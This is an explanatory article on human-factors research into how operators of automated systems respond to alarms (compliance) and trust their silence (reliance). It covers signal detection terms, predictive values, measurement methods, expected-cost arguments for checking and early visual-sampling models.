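# Responding to alarms and checking without them: how operators of automated systems divide their attention

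## What are the two ways of depending on an alarm?

People who oversee automated systems usually have other work to do, and they use alarms to learn when a monitored process needs their attention. Human-factors researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting as the alarm directs when it sounds. Reliance is taking the alarm's silence as proof that all is well, and so neither acting nor checking. An operator can be high in one and low in the other. For example, a pilot might respond to every alarm at once but still check the gauges between alarms in case the system has missed a problem.

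### A drone pilot and a set of gauges

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had student pilots fly a simulated drone. Each pilot steered it to a series of targets, circled each one while working a camera, and reported what was there, such as the weapons on the south side of a building. On the way, the pilot searched the ground image for small camouflaged objects. Gauges on the same screen showed the health of the onboard systems, and from time to time one of these systems failed. Each failure lasted 30 seconds. If the pilot had not reported it by then, the screen flashed red and a loud alarm sounded. Three of the four groups also had an automatic alert, a sound meant to come on as soon as a failure began.

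In this job, watching the gauges is supervisory control, which means overseeing automated processes and stepping in when needed instead of controlling them continuously. The engineer Thomas Sheridan described the move from active to supervisory control in 1970, and *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Academies, links it to the spread of automatic control and computing. The gauge readings are the raw data on which the alarm is based. Flying and searching are the concurrent tasks, which compete with monitoring for the pilot's attention.

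The two tasks compete directly, since a pilot who is reading the gauges cannot search the ground image. System monitoring also tends to rank low among a pilot's duties, which is one reason Wickens and colleagues thought it a natural job for an alert. With a perfect alert, the pilot could ignore the gauges until it sounded, but real alerts are sometimes wrong because they rely on imperfect sensors in a noisy world.

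### Four outcomes and one threshold

At any moment, the drone's alert is either sounding or silent, and the system it monitors has either failed or not. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, name the four combinations using terms from signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions based on uncertain evidence.

| | There is a real failure | There is no failure |
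|---|---|---|
| **The alarm sounds** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The alarm is silent** | Miss | Correct rejection |

A temperature or pressure can be slightly high or very high, so somebody has to choose the value at which the alarm goes off. This value is the threshold, and it converts graded evidence into a positive or negative decision (Swets, 1992, *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*). Choosing it is difficult because readings from healthy and failing systems overlap. A healthy system sometimes produces a worrying value, and a failing one may look nearly normal for a while.

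*User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, 2010) explains that a low alarm threshold catches more real failures but produces frequent false alarms, while a high threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. Moving the threshold is easy, but it only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Reducing both requires an alarm that better distinguishes healthy systems from failing ones, which usually depends on technology the user cannot change. The best setting can also differ from case to case. The paper gives the example of paediatric intensive care, where small children normally have faster heart rates than older ones, so a single threshold for every patient may set off needless alarms for some.

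An alarm is false-alarm-prone if most of its errors are false warnings, and miss-prone if most are failures it didn't report. Wickens and colleagues built one of each for their drone. Over ten real failures, the false-alarm-prone alert gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the miss-prone alert missed three failures and gave one false alarm. Both had a nominal reliability of 60 per cent, so a pilot could not tell from that figure alone which one was on board.

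Outside the laboratory, most designers set a low threshold and accept many false alarms. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, call this the engineering fail-safe approach. Where safety is at stake, a missed failure usually does more harm than a false alarm, so designers give priority to avoiding misses.

The reasoning is sound if false alarms do little harm, but operators sometimes respond to them by turning the alarm off. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) collects press accounts of such cases. In 1987, someone on an American warship off Bahrain had turned off the audible alarm of a system for tracking radar signals because its frequent beeps bothered him. The radar operator was looking away when a visual sign of an approaching Iraqi jet flashed up, and the attack killed 37 sailors. In 2006, controllers at Los Angeles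 International Airport switched off an aural alert after a false alarm, and two days later a turboprop taking off narrowly missed a regional jet. These accounts show how a threshold chosen to prevent misses can lead operators to silence the alarm, though they do not establish how often this happens or whether the sound would have changed the outcome.

### Compliance and reliance

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer named the two ways of depending on an alarm compliance and reliance. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), he offered this as a "possible distinction" between two dimensions of users' trust in a warning system. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), he made the two concepts part of a general analysis of how people respond to warnings and how they should.

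Wickens and colleagues apply the two terms to the drone pilot. When the alert sounds, a highly compliant pilot quickly drops the search and turns to the gauges. A reliant pilot assumes that the alert will sound whenever a gauge goes out of range, so he or she has no reason to look at the gauges while it is silent and can use that attention for flying and searching.

Compliance is fairly easy to observe because the operator does something after a signal. Reliance is harder to observe because the operator leaves something undone, so it mostly becomes visible when it weakens. A pilot who completely trusted an alarm's silence would have no reason to check the gauges before an alert sounded, so more of these unprompted checks mean less reliance. Each check also takes the pilot's eyes off concurrent tasks, which is why a miss-prone alarm can harm work that has nothing to do with the gauges.

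A pilot may also look at the gauges after an alarm sounds, to see whether it is right. A cross-check is any look at the raw data that tests what the alarm indicates. When the alarm is silent, a cross-check is also an unprompted check. After an alarm, it belongs with compliance, as a step between obeying the alarm outright and ignoring it.

With some alarms, the operator has no other way to check for the hazard. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, mention remote smoke detectors and in-flight icing alerts. Meyer's 2004 example was also of this kind, a simplified cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot who doubts that silence means there is no ice cannot look to check, so weak reliance would appear as a precaution, such as turning on the carburettor heat without waiting for the warning.

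It is safer to treat compliance and reliance as behaviour than as dimensions of trust, which is how Meyer's first paper described them. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, argue for this because trust and behaviour do not correspond closely. Some users report high trust in an automated system but choose to do the work by hand, while others report low trust but use a poor system anyway, particularly when they are busy. Researchers can also observe what people do when an alarm sounds or stays silent without first determining how they feel about it.

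In everyday English, relying on an alarm means depending on it in any way, including responding when it sounds. Researchers use "reliance" in both this broad sense and Meyer's narrow one. Onnasch and colleagues, for example, define reliance in Meyer's way but also write of operators calibrating their "reliance on automation" in general. From here on, "reliance" by itself always has Meyer's narrow sense, and "dependence" means acting on what an alarm or other aid indicates, whether it sounds or stays silent. The exceptions are "over-reliance" and "under-reliance", which are too well established to rename. They keep the broad sense and mean depending on an aid more, or less, than its accuracy and the consequences of error justify.

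### What a sound is worth, and what a silence is worth

How much should a pilot believe the alert? The answer is one number when it sounds and another when it is silent. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that there is a real failure, given that the alarm has sounded. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the probability that there is no failure, given that the alarm is silent. Manzey and colleagues write them as proportions of the four outcomes:

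PPV = hits / (hits + false alarms)

NPV = correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses)

Each formula uses one row of the table above. False alarms lower the PPV and misses lower the NPV.

Engineers more often describe an alarm by its hit rate, the share of real failures for which it sounds, and its false-alarm rate, the share of cases without a failure in which it sounds. Cazares calls these rates the developer's view of a system and calls the predictive values the operator's view. A developer testing the system knows which cases contain a failure and checks how the alarm responded, while an operator has to guess from the alarm whether there is a failure.

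Getting from one view to the other takes a third quantity, the base rate, which is how often real failures occur before any alarm is considered. With *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate, Bayes's theorem gives:

PPV = *hb* / [*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

NPV = (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) / [(1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) + (1 − *h*)*b*]

When failures are rare, *b* is close to zero and 1 − *b* is close to one. The false-alarm term then makes up most of the first fraction's denominator, so the PPV is low even for a very good detector, while the NPV is close to one. An operator in a safe, well-run plant should therefore expect most alarms to be false and nearly every silence to be justified, even when nothing is wrong with the alarm.

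The base rate also depends partly on the operator, as Meyer and Yuval Bitan pointed out in *Why Better Operators Receive Worse Warnings* (2002). A skilled operator stops problems early, so the alarm has fewer real failures to detect and a larger share of its alarms are false.

Cazares cautions that the NPV can be calculated only where a system sorts separate items, such as pieces of air cargo, because only then can anyone count the correct rejections. A drone's gauges are monitored continuously, so there is no natural number of non-events to count. Experimenters often solve this by dividing time into trials. Dixon and colleagues used trials of exactly 30 seconds, with at most one failure in each.

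Meyer's prediction follows from the rows of the table. When the alarm sounds, it is either a hit or a false alarm, and how often the alarm misses failures has no bearing on which. When the alarm is silent, the silence is either a miss or a correct rejection, and the share of false alarms among past warnings is equally irrelevant. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, state most clearly what a rational operator would therefore do. Of the two values, compliance should depend only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV.

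If that is right, an operator whose alarm is prone to false alarms should become slow or reluctant to respond to it but not check the gauges while it is silent, and an operator whose alarm is prone to misses should respond promptly and check the gauges often. Lowering the alarm's threshold would then reduce unprompted checks but increase hesitation when the alarm sounds. Dixon and colleagues note that Meyer implied this independence but did not assert it, and later experiments, including their own, have only partly confirmed it.

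### From "cry wolf" to two kinds of response

Research on false alarms began with how people respond when an alarm sounds. *Cry Wolf* (1984), by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, is named after the fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours stop coming after too many false calls. In the "cry-wolf" effect, people who have met many false alarms react slowly to the next one or ignore it. Breznitz examined how the effect varies with the pacing of warnings and the probability of the threat, and whether explaining the causes of false alarms can restore a warning system's credibility.

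The effect is not universal. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that the actual share of false tornado warnings in a county in the southeastern United States did not predict whether residents took protective action. Residents' impressions of that share did not correlate with the real figure either, and they thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. That may be why the false alarms had so little effect on their response. An operator who deals with the same alarm all day has a much better chance to learn how often it is wrong.

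Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the alarm and the human monitor as a single detection system. The alarm makes a first decision, and the person then examines the data and confirms or rejects that decision. Their analysis showed that the two together do not perform best at the threshold designers usually choose, which is the one that gives the alarm alone its best detection and false-alarm rates. The right setting depends on how the person monitors and how much other work there is.

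Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) drew attention to the positive predictive value (PPV) of warnings in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*. Participants did a tracking task, with bonuses and penalties that depended on their tracking and on how quickly they responded to warnings. They responded quickly when the PPV was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At intermediate values, their response times split into a fast group and a slow one. Getty and colleagues judged these strategies essentially optimal for the payoffs. This suggests that responding slowly to an alarm that is usually false can be a sensible use of limited attention, even though it looks careless.

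The work described so far mainly concerned what people do after a warning. Meyer's 2001 experiment also addressed what they do without one. Students judged items in a task resembling the control of a production process, with a binary warning indicator. Meyer varied the indicator's validity and how close it was to the item being judged. The students adjusted only partly to its validity, and they kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment, especially when the warning was built into the display they had to read. Meyer concluded that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions, one for the warning and one for its absence.

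## How are responses to alarms and unprompted checks measured?

When an operator responds to an alarm by pressing a button, experimenters can time the gap between the two events. They can't time reliance this way, because an operator who trusts the alarm's silence just carries on with other work. An operator who has forgotten about the gauges or is too busy to look at them does the same, so researchers infer reliance from measures such as where operators look, how often they open the monitored display, and how well they perform the concurrent task.

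### After the alarm sounds

The simplest measure of compliance is the response rate, the share of alarms after which the operator does what the alarm calls for. It shows whether people have begun to ignore an alarm. It is less useful when they answer nearly every alarm but do so slowly, so researchers also record the response time, from the start of the alarm to the operator's report. Reading the two together helps because the average response time covers only answered alarms, and can be short even when operators ignored many others.

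To respond, the operator has to break off the concurrent task, look at the gauges, read them and decide. In their drone experiment, Wickens and colleagues separated the first step from the others by tracking the pilots' eyes. They went through the eye-movement records by hand and measured the delay from each alert to the first look at the gauges. In the group that had no alert, they measured the delay from the failure.

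During busy periods, pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert took about 18.5 seconds longer to report a failure than pilots with a perfect alert, but only 11.5 seconds longer to look at the gauges. Wickens and colleagues attributed the remaining time, which they put at 7.5 seconds after rounding, to pilots checking the gauges to make sure the alert was true. This estimate is rough because the false-alarm-prone alert also missed one failure, which could have lengthened the average time to report without affecting the delay after an alert. Still, response time alone would have combined the delay before pilots looked, when a possible failure went unexamined, with the time they spent cross-checking the alert.

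### While the alarm is silent

One measure of reliance is the share of time an operator spends looking at the monitored display when no alarm is sounding. Wickens and colleagues divided the drone pilot's screen into four areas (the ground image, the navigation map, the gauges and a message box) and calculated the percentage of time each pilot spent looking at each. They analysed only the calmer stretches of flight, when the pilot was not inspecting a target, because that is when a pilot depends on the alert to learn of a failure. The published percentages add up to between 104 and 111 for each group, so they are better suited to comparing groups than to giving exact shares of time.

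Tracking people's gaze also doesn't reliably measure what they notice. A person can look straight at a gauge without taking in its reading, or catch a sudden change from the corner of the eye. Wickens and colleagues observed that pilots with the miss-prone alert looked at the gauges more than pilots with no alert, yet detected failures no better. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gaze figures come from the calm periods, when all four groups reported every failure and extra looking could not have raised the detection rate.

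The same share of gaze can also come from different habits. Ten per cent of a minute is six seconds, which could be one long look or six short ones spread evenly. With the short looks, the pilot would see a failure within about ten seconds, while with the single look it could go unseen for most of a minute. This is a reason to count looks as well as time them. In *Self-initiated and respondent actions in a simulated control task*, Bitan and Meyer (2007) had participants look after three stations that needed intervention at different rates, with warning cues to indicate when a station needed attention. They recorded how often participants inspected each station and how they responded to the warnings. Inspections that no warning called for are unprompted checks.

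An experimenter without an eye tracker can record when participants check the raw data by hiding it until they switch to it. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, had participants use a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while also watching for threats, which were always human figures, in a set of four photographs. An automated aid indicated whether the photographs contained a threat. Participants could see only one of the two displays at a time, and every ten-second trial began on the joystick task. They had to switch displays to check the photographs, so every check left a record.

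This makes checks easy to count but also more disruptive. Each switch took half a second and hid the joystick task, whereas a pilot can glance at a gauge and back again. People would probably check more often if checking were that easy. The aid also announced "safe" when it found no threat, rather than staying silent. No alarm called for a check after that message, but the message may have reminded participants that there was something to check.

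Performance on the concurrent task is a third source of evidence. Dixon and colleagues put a joystick task and a gauge on the same screen and used the error in the joystick task to infer how much attention participants gave the gauge. The ball participants steered floated quickly towards the edge if they left it alone, so even a short lapse would increase the error. The gauge was deliberately hard to check, because participants had to work out its value and decide whether it was within a range such as 5,500 plus or minus 800.

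Dixon and colleagues measured steering error only from the start of each trial until a failure or false alarm began, a period of 5 to 12 seconds. Nothing had yet drawn attention to the gauge, so they took poorer steering as a sign that participants were watching it unprompted and therefore relying less on the alarm. They got the same results when they repeated the analysis using only trials with no failure and no alarm.

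The inference is reasonable, but people can steer badly for other reasons. Dixon and colleagues suggested that frequent alarm sounds might be disruptive, and that disruption could be mistaken for weak reliance in a group that hears many false alarms. The choice of task matters too. The drone pilots protected their most important job, flying to the targets and reporting on them, and did it about equally well whatever alert they had. If extra monitoring hurt their performance at all, it did so in their search for camouflaged objects. An experimenter who had measured only the flying would have concluded that alert quality made no difference to how pilots divided their attention.

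### Counting blind and verified responses

When an experiment records checks, researchers can sort each response by whether the operator looked at the raw data first. Schuler and Yang call a response blind if the operator follows the aid without a cross-check, and they define two rates:

Blind compliance = P(report and no cross-check | alarm)

Blind reliance = P(no report and no cross-check | silence)

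P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given", so blind compliance is the share of alarms that the operator reports as real without looking. Blind reliance is the share of silent periods in which the operator neither reports a problem nor looks for one, which closely matches the narrow meaning of reliance.

In a verified response, the operator checks first and then follows the aid. In Schuler and Yang's smoke detector example, a person who leaves the building as soon as the alarm rings shows blind compliance, while one who searches for fire or smoke before deciding to leave shows verified compliance. Schuler and Yang define verified responses only in words, but the matching formula for verified compliance would be P(report and cross-check | alarm).

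The corresponding term for silence, "verified reliance", describes an operator who hears no alarm, checks anyway and finds no problem. The name is awkward because, in Meyer's sense, this operator is not relying on the silence.

Suppose an operator hears 20 alarms. She reports eight without looking, ignores two without looking and checks the other ten. She finds that six of those ten are real and reports them. Her response rate is 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent, but her blind compliance is 40 per cent. The difference is the 30 per cent of alarms that she reported after checking them.

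Low blind compliance can therefore mean two quite different things. An operator who ignores every alarm scores zero, and so does one who carefully checks every alarm. Schuler and Yang used the label "extreme disuse" for anyone whose blind compliance or blind reliance was below 10 per cent, which puts these two operators in the same category. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, his doctoral dissertation, separated them by adding a rate for rejecting the aid without looking and another for cross-checking. After an alarm, the three rates are:

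- **Blind compliance:** the operator reports a problem without checking.
- **Blind non-compliance:** the operator dismisses the alarm without checking.
- **Alarm cross-checking:** the operator checks, whatever he or she then decides.

These percentages add up to 100, and a matching set covers the periods without an alarm. The cross-checking rate during those periods is the most direct measure of unprompted checking that this kind of experiment provides.

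Averages of these rates can hide what individuals do. Near the end of Schuler and Yang's experiment, mean blind compliance was 54 per cent, but 31 of the 41 participants were above 90 per cent or below 10 per cent. When a person follows, or ignores, nearly every indication from an aid, researchers call it extreme responding. They can detect it only by looking at each person's rates separately.

### Why an unaided baseline matters

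Including a group with no alarm can show whether operators who have alarms rely on them. If a group with a good alarm and a group with a poor one check the gauges equally rarely when the alarm is silent, both may be relying on their alarms, or people with this job may seldom check the gauges anyway. If operators without an alarm check much more often, both alarms are producing reliance, and to about the same degree. If they check just as rarely, neither alarm is producing reliance.

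Vashitz and colleagues (2009), in *Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders*, studied computerised reminders that prompt physicians to follow treatment guidelines. They argued that responses to these reminders should be compared with what physicians do without a reminder system, rather than with responses to another kind of reminder, because a physician who prescribes a drug after a reminder might have prescribed it anyway.

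Physicians' responses to a reminder system can be measured against how often they act without it. After a reminder, a physician may act more often than without the system, which is compliance, or less often. When no reminder appears, the physician may act less often than without the system, which is reliance, or more often. Vashitz and colleagues added "spillover" and "reactance" to Meyer's compliance and reliance, and considered the resulting set of four responses exhaustive. They applied their measures to data from a large reminder system for patients with cardiovascular disease and found evidence of compliance but not of reliance.

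In a laboratory experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, participants saw a blurred grid of nine digits for two seconds and had to say whether it contained a 3. In some blocks of trials, a red or green rectangle appeared first to indicate "target" or "no target", and blocks without this aid served as the baseline. The main measure was signal detection theory's cutoff, or *C*, which Meyer had also used in his 2001 experiment.

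The cutoff is the human counterpart of an alarm's threshold: how much evidence a person needs before saying that a target is present. A cutoff of zero means no leaning towards either answer. A negative cutoff means that the person says "target" readily, and a positive one means that he or she wants stronger evidence. The formula is:

*C* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of targets that the person reports, and *F* is the share of target-free images in which the person reports a target. These are the person's own rates, not the alarm's. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1.

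The researcher calculates *C* separately for trials without an aid (control), trials with an alarm (alert) and trials in which the aid indicates no target (no-alert). The two measures are then simple differences:

Compliance = *C* control − *C* alert

Reliance = *C* no-alert − *C* control

Both are positive if the aid moves the person in the direction it indicates. An alarm should make the person readier to report a target, which lowers the cutoff, while silence should make the person less ready and raise it. Here are some invented figures for one person:

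| Condition | Targets reported (*H*) | False reports (*F*) | Cutoff (*C*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Alarm | 0.93 | 0.69 | −1.0 |
| Silence | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.5 |

Compliance is 0 − (−1.0) = 1.0 and reliance is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the alarm shifts this person's judgement twice as far as the silence does. The aid changes only how readily the person says yes. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets, measured by the sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), stays at about 1 in every row.

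Suppose instead that the same person also had a cautious cutoff of 0.5 when working without an aid. Reliance would then be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The person's behaviour in silence is the same as before, but the silence did not cause it. We need the unaided trials to tell these two cases apart.

A baseline can also change as people learn the task, so Wiczorek and colleagues ran two unaided blocks and compared each aided block with the unaided block just before it. They also subtracted response times in the same way, counting faster correct answers with the aid as compliance or reliance. This works only if the person has to answer on every trial, because a drone pilot who rightly does nothing while the alarm is silent has no response time to measure.

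The cutoff also has limits. In the digit task, everyone saw the grid whether the rectangle was red or green, so "reliance" meant needing stronger evidence to report a target, not leaving the raw data unread like the pilot who ignores the gauges. The calculation also requires separate trials with known answers. People must make enough errors on them, because *z* is infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 1. To avoid this problem when calculating sensitivity, Dixon and colleagues counted half an error for anyone who made none. In a working control room, the true answers may be uncertain, and switching off the alarm to get a baseline could be dangerous.

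The baseline shows how far an aid has moved someone, but not whether it should have moved them further. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes another comparison, between a person's cutoff after each indication and the optimal cutoff for that indication. A difference between these cutoffs is a sign of over- or under-reliance in the broad sense. The two standards can lead to different conclusions about the same person. For example, Wiczorek and colleagues' participants complied with the alarms relative to the baseline, but would have done better still by simply following the cues.

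### Agreement with the aid

Many experiments report only how often the person's final answer matches the aid's. Agreement is easy to record, but it can reflect the person's own judgement. Schuler points out that people who can always see what is actually happening will agree with an aid exactly as often as it is right. If an alarm is right 90 per cent of the time, someone who ignores it and reads the gauges perfectly will agree with it 90 per cent of the time. Making the alarm more accurate would raise agreement even if the person still ignored it.

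In a meta-analysis of 22 studies in Schuler's dissertation, agreement with alarms averaged 74 per cent, while blind compliance, or accepting alarms without checking, averaged 44 per cent. A reader who confused the two measures would greatly overestimate how often operators accept alarms without checking. The difference between the two figures doesn't estimate how often people checked, because they come largely from different experiments. Cross-checking after alarms averaged 59 per cent, which adds up to more than 100 per cent with blind compliance, and this could not happen within a single experiment.

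People may agree with an alarm only after checking it themselves, so a high agreement rate doesn't necessarily mean they relied on the alarm. In Dixon and colleagues' study, participants with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with 93 per cent of its true alarms, which looks like strong compliance. However, participants with no aid had a sensitivity of about 3, and an unbiased person with that sensitivity would be right about 93 per cent of the time. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid also took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with a perfect aid, which suggests that they were checking. Dixon and colleagues concluded that participants had agreed only after double-checking the gauge.

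Agreement with an aid is more informative when the aid is wrong, because a person who has read the gauge correctly will then disagree. Participants agreed with 35 per cent of the false-alarm-prone aid's false alarms but only 5 per cent of the miss-prone aid's misses. Dixon and colleagues took this to mean that people with the miss-prone aid checked the gauge during silence more than people with the false-alarm-prone aid checked it during alarms. This analysis needs many errors. Each of their imperfect aids made 32 errors in 80 trials, far more than most operators would tolerate at work.

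### Asking people how they feel

Ratings are easy to collect and need no eye tracker or hidden display. Wiczorek and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence after each decision on a seven-point scale, and treated higher confidence with the aid than without it as a sign of compliance or reliance. The ratings did not match behaviour. As participants gained experience, compliance increased when measured by cutoffs but fell to almost nothing when measured by confidence.

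Over the same period, the time that participants saved after an alarm fell from 0.52 to 0.29 seconds, possibly because they had become faster at the task without the aid, which left less time for it to save. A researcher who used only one of these three measures could have reported that compliance was growing, shrinking or disappearing, depending on which one they chose.

Ratings of trust can diverge from behaviour in a similar way. Schuler asked participants to rate their trust in an aid after every trial. The ratings did not change significantly over the experiment, while blind reliance rose. Behavioural measures avoid this problem, but Drnec and colleagues point out that they come too late to prevent a mistake, because the operator has already acted or failed to act. In their 2016 review, they proposed research into physiological signs of the decision that comes before the behaviour, but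 they did not offer a tested way to tell in advance that an operator was about to ignore an alarm or skip a check.

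## When should an operator respond, and how often check?

Whether an operator responds or checks too often or too rarely depends on how likely a failure is and how serious each kind of mistake is, so counting responses and checks is not enough to judge. The usual standard is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, which is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes.

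Suppose an operator watches a plant for 10,000 equal intervals, and a failure occurs in 100 of them (1 per cent). The operator has one of two alarms. Both have a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, but one has a hit rate of 95 per cent and the other 60 per cent. Ignoring a failure costs 1,000, acting when nothing is wrong costs 10, and checking the raw data costs 1. To keep the arithmetic short, necessary action costs nothing. A check always reveals a failure in time to prevent the loss, and acting on a true alarm also prevents it.

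| | 95 per cent hit rate | 60 per cent hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 95 | 60 |
| False alarms | 495 | 495 |
| Misses | 5 | 40 |
| Correct rejections | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| PPV | 95/590 = 0.16 | 60/555 = 0.11 |
| 1 − NPV | 5/9,410 = 0.0005 | 40/9,445 = 0.0042 |

The last row is the probability that there is a failure even though the alarm is silent.

### Acting on an alarm without verifying it

If the operator has no way to verify an alarm, the only choices are to act and to ignore it. Acting is a waste if the alarm is false, so its expected cost is (1 − PPV) × 10. Ignoring does harm if the alarm is true, so its expected cost is PPV × 1,000. Acting is cheaper when:

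PPV > cost of needless action / (cost of needless action + cost of an ignored failure)

Here the threshold is 10/1,010, or about 0.01. The probability that an alarm is true is well above this for both alarms, so the operator should act every time either sounds. Although 84 per cent of the better alarm's 590 alarms are false, acting on all of them costs 4,950, while ignoring them all costs 95,000.

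The answer would be different if a needless response were expensive. If acting meant shutting down the plant, and a needless shutdown cost 10,000, the threshold would rise to 0.91 and the operator should ignore every alarm. We therefore can't tell from a PPV of 0.16 alone whether an operator who ignores an alarm is being careless.

The same calculation applies when the alarm is silent and the operator can take a precaution but cannot check, as with carburettor ice. If the costs were those of the example, the precaution would be worth taking only when the probability of a failure despite the silence (1 − NPV) was above 0.01, and neither alarm misses enough failures for that.

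### Why an accurate alarm is usually false

The better alarm detects 95 per cent of failures and sounds in 5 per cent of healthy intervals. Because healthy intervals outnumber failures 99 to one, about five in six of its alarms are false.

Improving the hit rate barely raises the PPV, which would still be only 0.17 if the alarm caught all 100 failures. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to just under 1 per cent.

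A change in the base rate has a much larger effect. If failures were ten times as common, the same alarm would produce 950 hits and 450 false alarms, for a PPV of 0.68. But it would also miss 50 failures instead of 5, so operators could rely less on its silence. Manzey and colleagues designed their experiments around this relationship, changing only how often critical events occurred. PPVs ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, while the NPV fell from 0.98 to 0.41, which means that at the highest base rate a critical event was present more than half the time when the alarm was silent.

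### Why the best policy is all or nothing

An operator who knows that most alarms are false might respond to only some of them. In probability matching, people respond to an alarm about as often as it is right, so they would respond to about 16 per cent of alarms from the better system. If the operator picks these alarms at random, about 80 of the 95 true ones go unanswered, and the total cost is about 80,500, compared with 4,950 for responding to every alarm.

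No other compromise does better. If the operator responds to a share *r* of the alarms, the expected cost per alarm is:

*r* × (1 − PPV) × 10 + (1 − *r*) × PPV × 1,000

This is a straight line in *r*, so it is lowest at *r* = 0 or *r* = 1, unless the PPV is exactly at the threshold, where every value of *r* gives the same cost. The cost-minimising policy is therefore extreme responding, which means responding to every alarm or to none, but people in experiments often match probabilities instead.

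Matching also does worse when both kinds of error are equally serious. If 80 per cent of alarms are true, a person who follows them all is right 80 per cent of the time. A person who follows a random 80 per cent of them is right only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

The argument assumes that the operator cannot tell one alarm from another. But suppose alarms during maintenance are nearly always false and alarms at other times are often true. The two groups then have different PPVs, and the best policy may be to ignore the first and respond to the second. An operator who did this would have an intermediate overall response rate without matching probabilities.

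An operator with some independent evidence should combine it with the alarm, but can do worse this way than by following the alarm alone. In the blurred-digit experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, following the cues alone would have given a sensitivity (*d′*) of 1.93 with the weaker aids and 3.03 with the stronger ones. Participants who had both the cue and the image gave too much weight to what they saw for themselves, and reached only 1.46 and 2.39 in their last aided block.

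### When a check is worth its cost

An operator who can look at the raw data can check an alarm instead of acting at once or ignoring it. With the better alarm, the expected cost is 8.4 for acting at once, 161 for ignoring the alarm and 1 for checking it. With the poorer alarm, the expected costs are 8.9, 108 and 1. Checking has by far the lowest expected cost in both cases because it avoids nearly all needless actions and misses no failures.

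In the example, checking an alarm is better than ignoring it when PPV × 1,000 is greater than 1, and better than acting at once when (1 − PPV) × 10 is greater than 1. Checking is therefore best when PPV is between 0.001 and 0.9. Above 0.9, so few alarms are false that the operator should act without checking.

Manzey and colleagues expected people to cross-check most often at a PPV of 0.5, where they are least certain whether an alarm is true. A check is also most valuable there if acting on a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a true one. If one error is worse, a check is most valuable at the PPV where acting and ignoring have equal expected losses. In the example, this PPV is about 0.01. The operator can then be 99 per cent sure that the alarm is false, but ignoring a true one would be very harmful.

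During silence, the operator should check when:

(1 − NPV) × loss that a check would prevent > cost of the check

Checking while the alarm is silent costs 1. With the better alarm, a check saves about 0.5 on average, so it isn't worth making, but with the poorer alarm it saves about 4.2, so it is. Checking becomes worthwhile when the alarm misses between nine and ten of the 100 failures, a hit rate of about 91 per cent.

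The table below shows what three policies would cost over all 10,000 intervals.

| Policy | 95 per cent hit rate | 60 per cent hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Act on every alarm, never check | 9,950 | 44,950 |
| Check after every alarm, never in silence | 5,590 | 40,555 |
| Check in every interval | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With the poorer alarm, the best policy is to check in every interval, as the operator would with no alarm. The alarm is therefore useless, even though it detects most failures. An alarm can save the operator work only if its silence is reliable enough to make some checks unnecessary.

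This result depends on a low penalty for checking. If the penalty for each check were 5 instead of 1, the operator should still check after an alarm but no longer during silence, and the poorer alarm would be useful again. The penalty usually comes mostly from time taken away from other tasks, so the same operator may be right to check often on a quiet shift and seldom on a busy one.

### How long to wait between checks

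The example treats each interval separately, as if a failure missed in one did all its damage before the next began. Many failures last longer, and a gauge may drift towards a dangerous value over several minutes. The operator then has to decide how long to wait before looking again. Engineers studied this problem in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly for instruments that had no alarm.

John Senders (1964), in *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller*, started from the fact that a person's eyes can fixate on only one place at a time, so an operator has to attend to instruments in sequence. He used the sampling theorem from communications engineering to work out how often each instrument needs a look. A signal's bandwidth, *W*, is the highest frequency at which it fluctuates, and anyone who reads the signal at least 2*W* times a second can reconstruct it completely. A pointer with a bandwidth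 of 0.05 cycles per second therefore needs a look every ten seconds, and one with a bandwidth of 0.48 needs about one every second.

Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, set out how this leads to a measure of workload. The share of an operator's time that one instrument takes up is the number of looks per second multiplied by the length of each look:

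*T* = 2*W* × [*K* log₂(*A*/*E*) + *C*]

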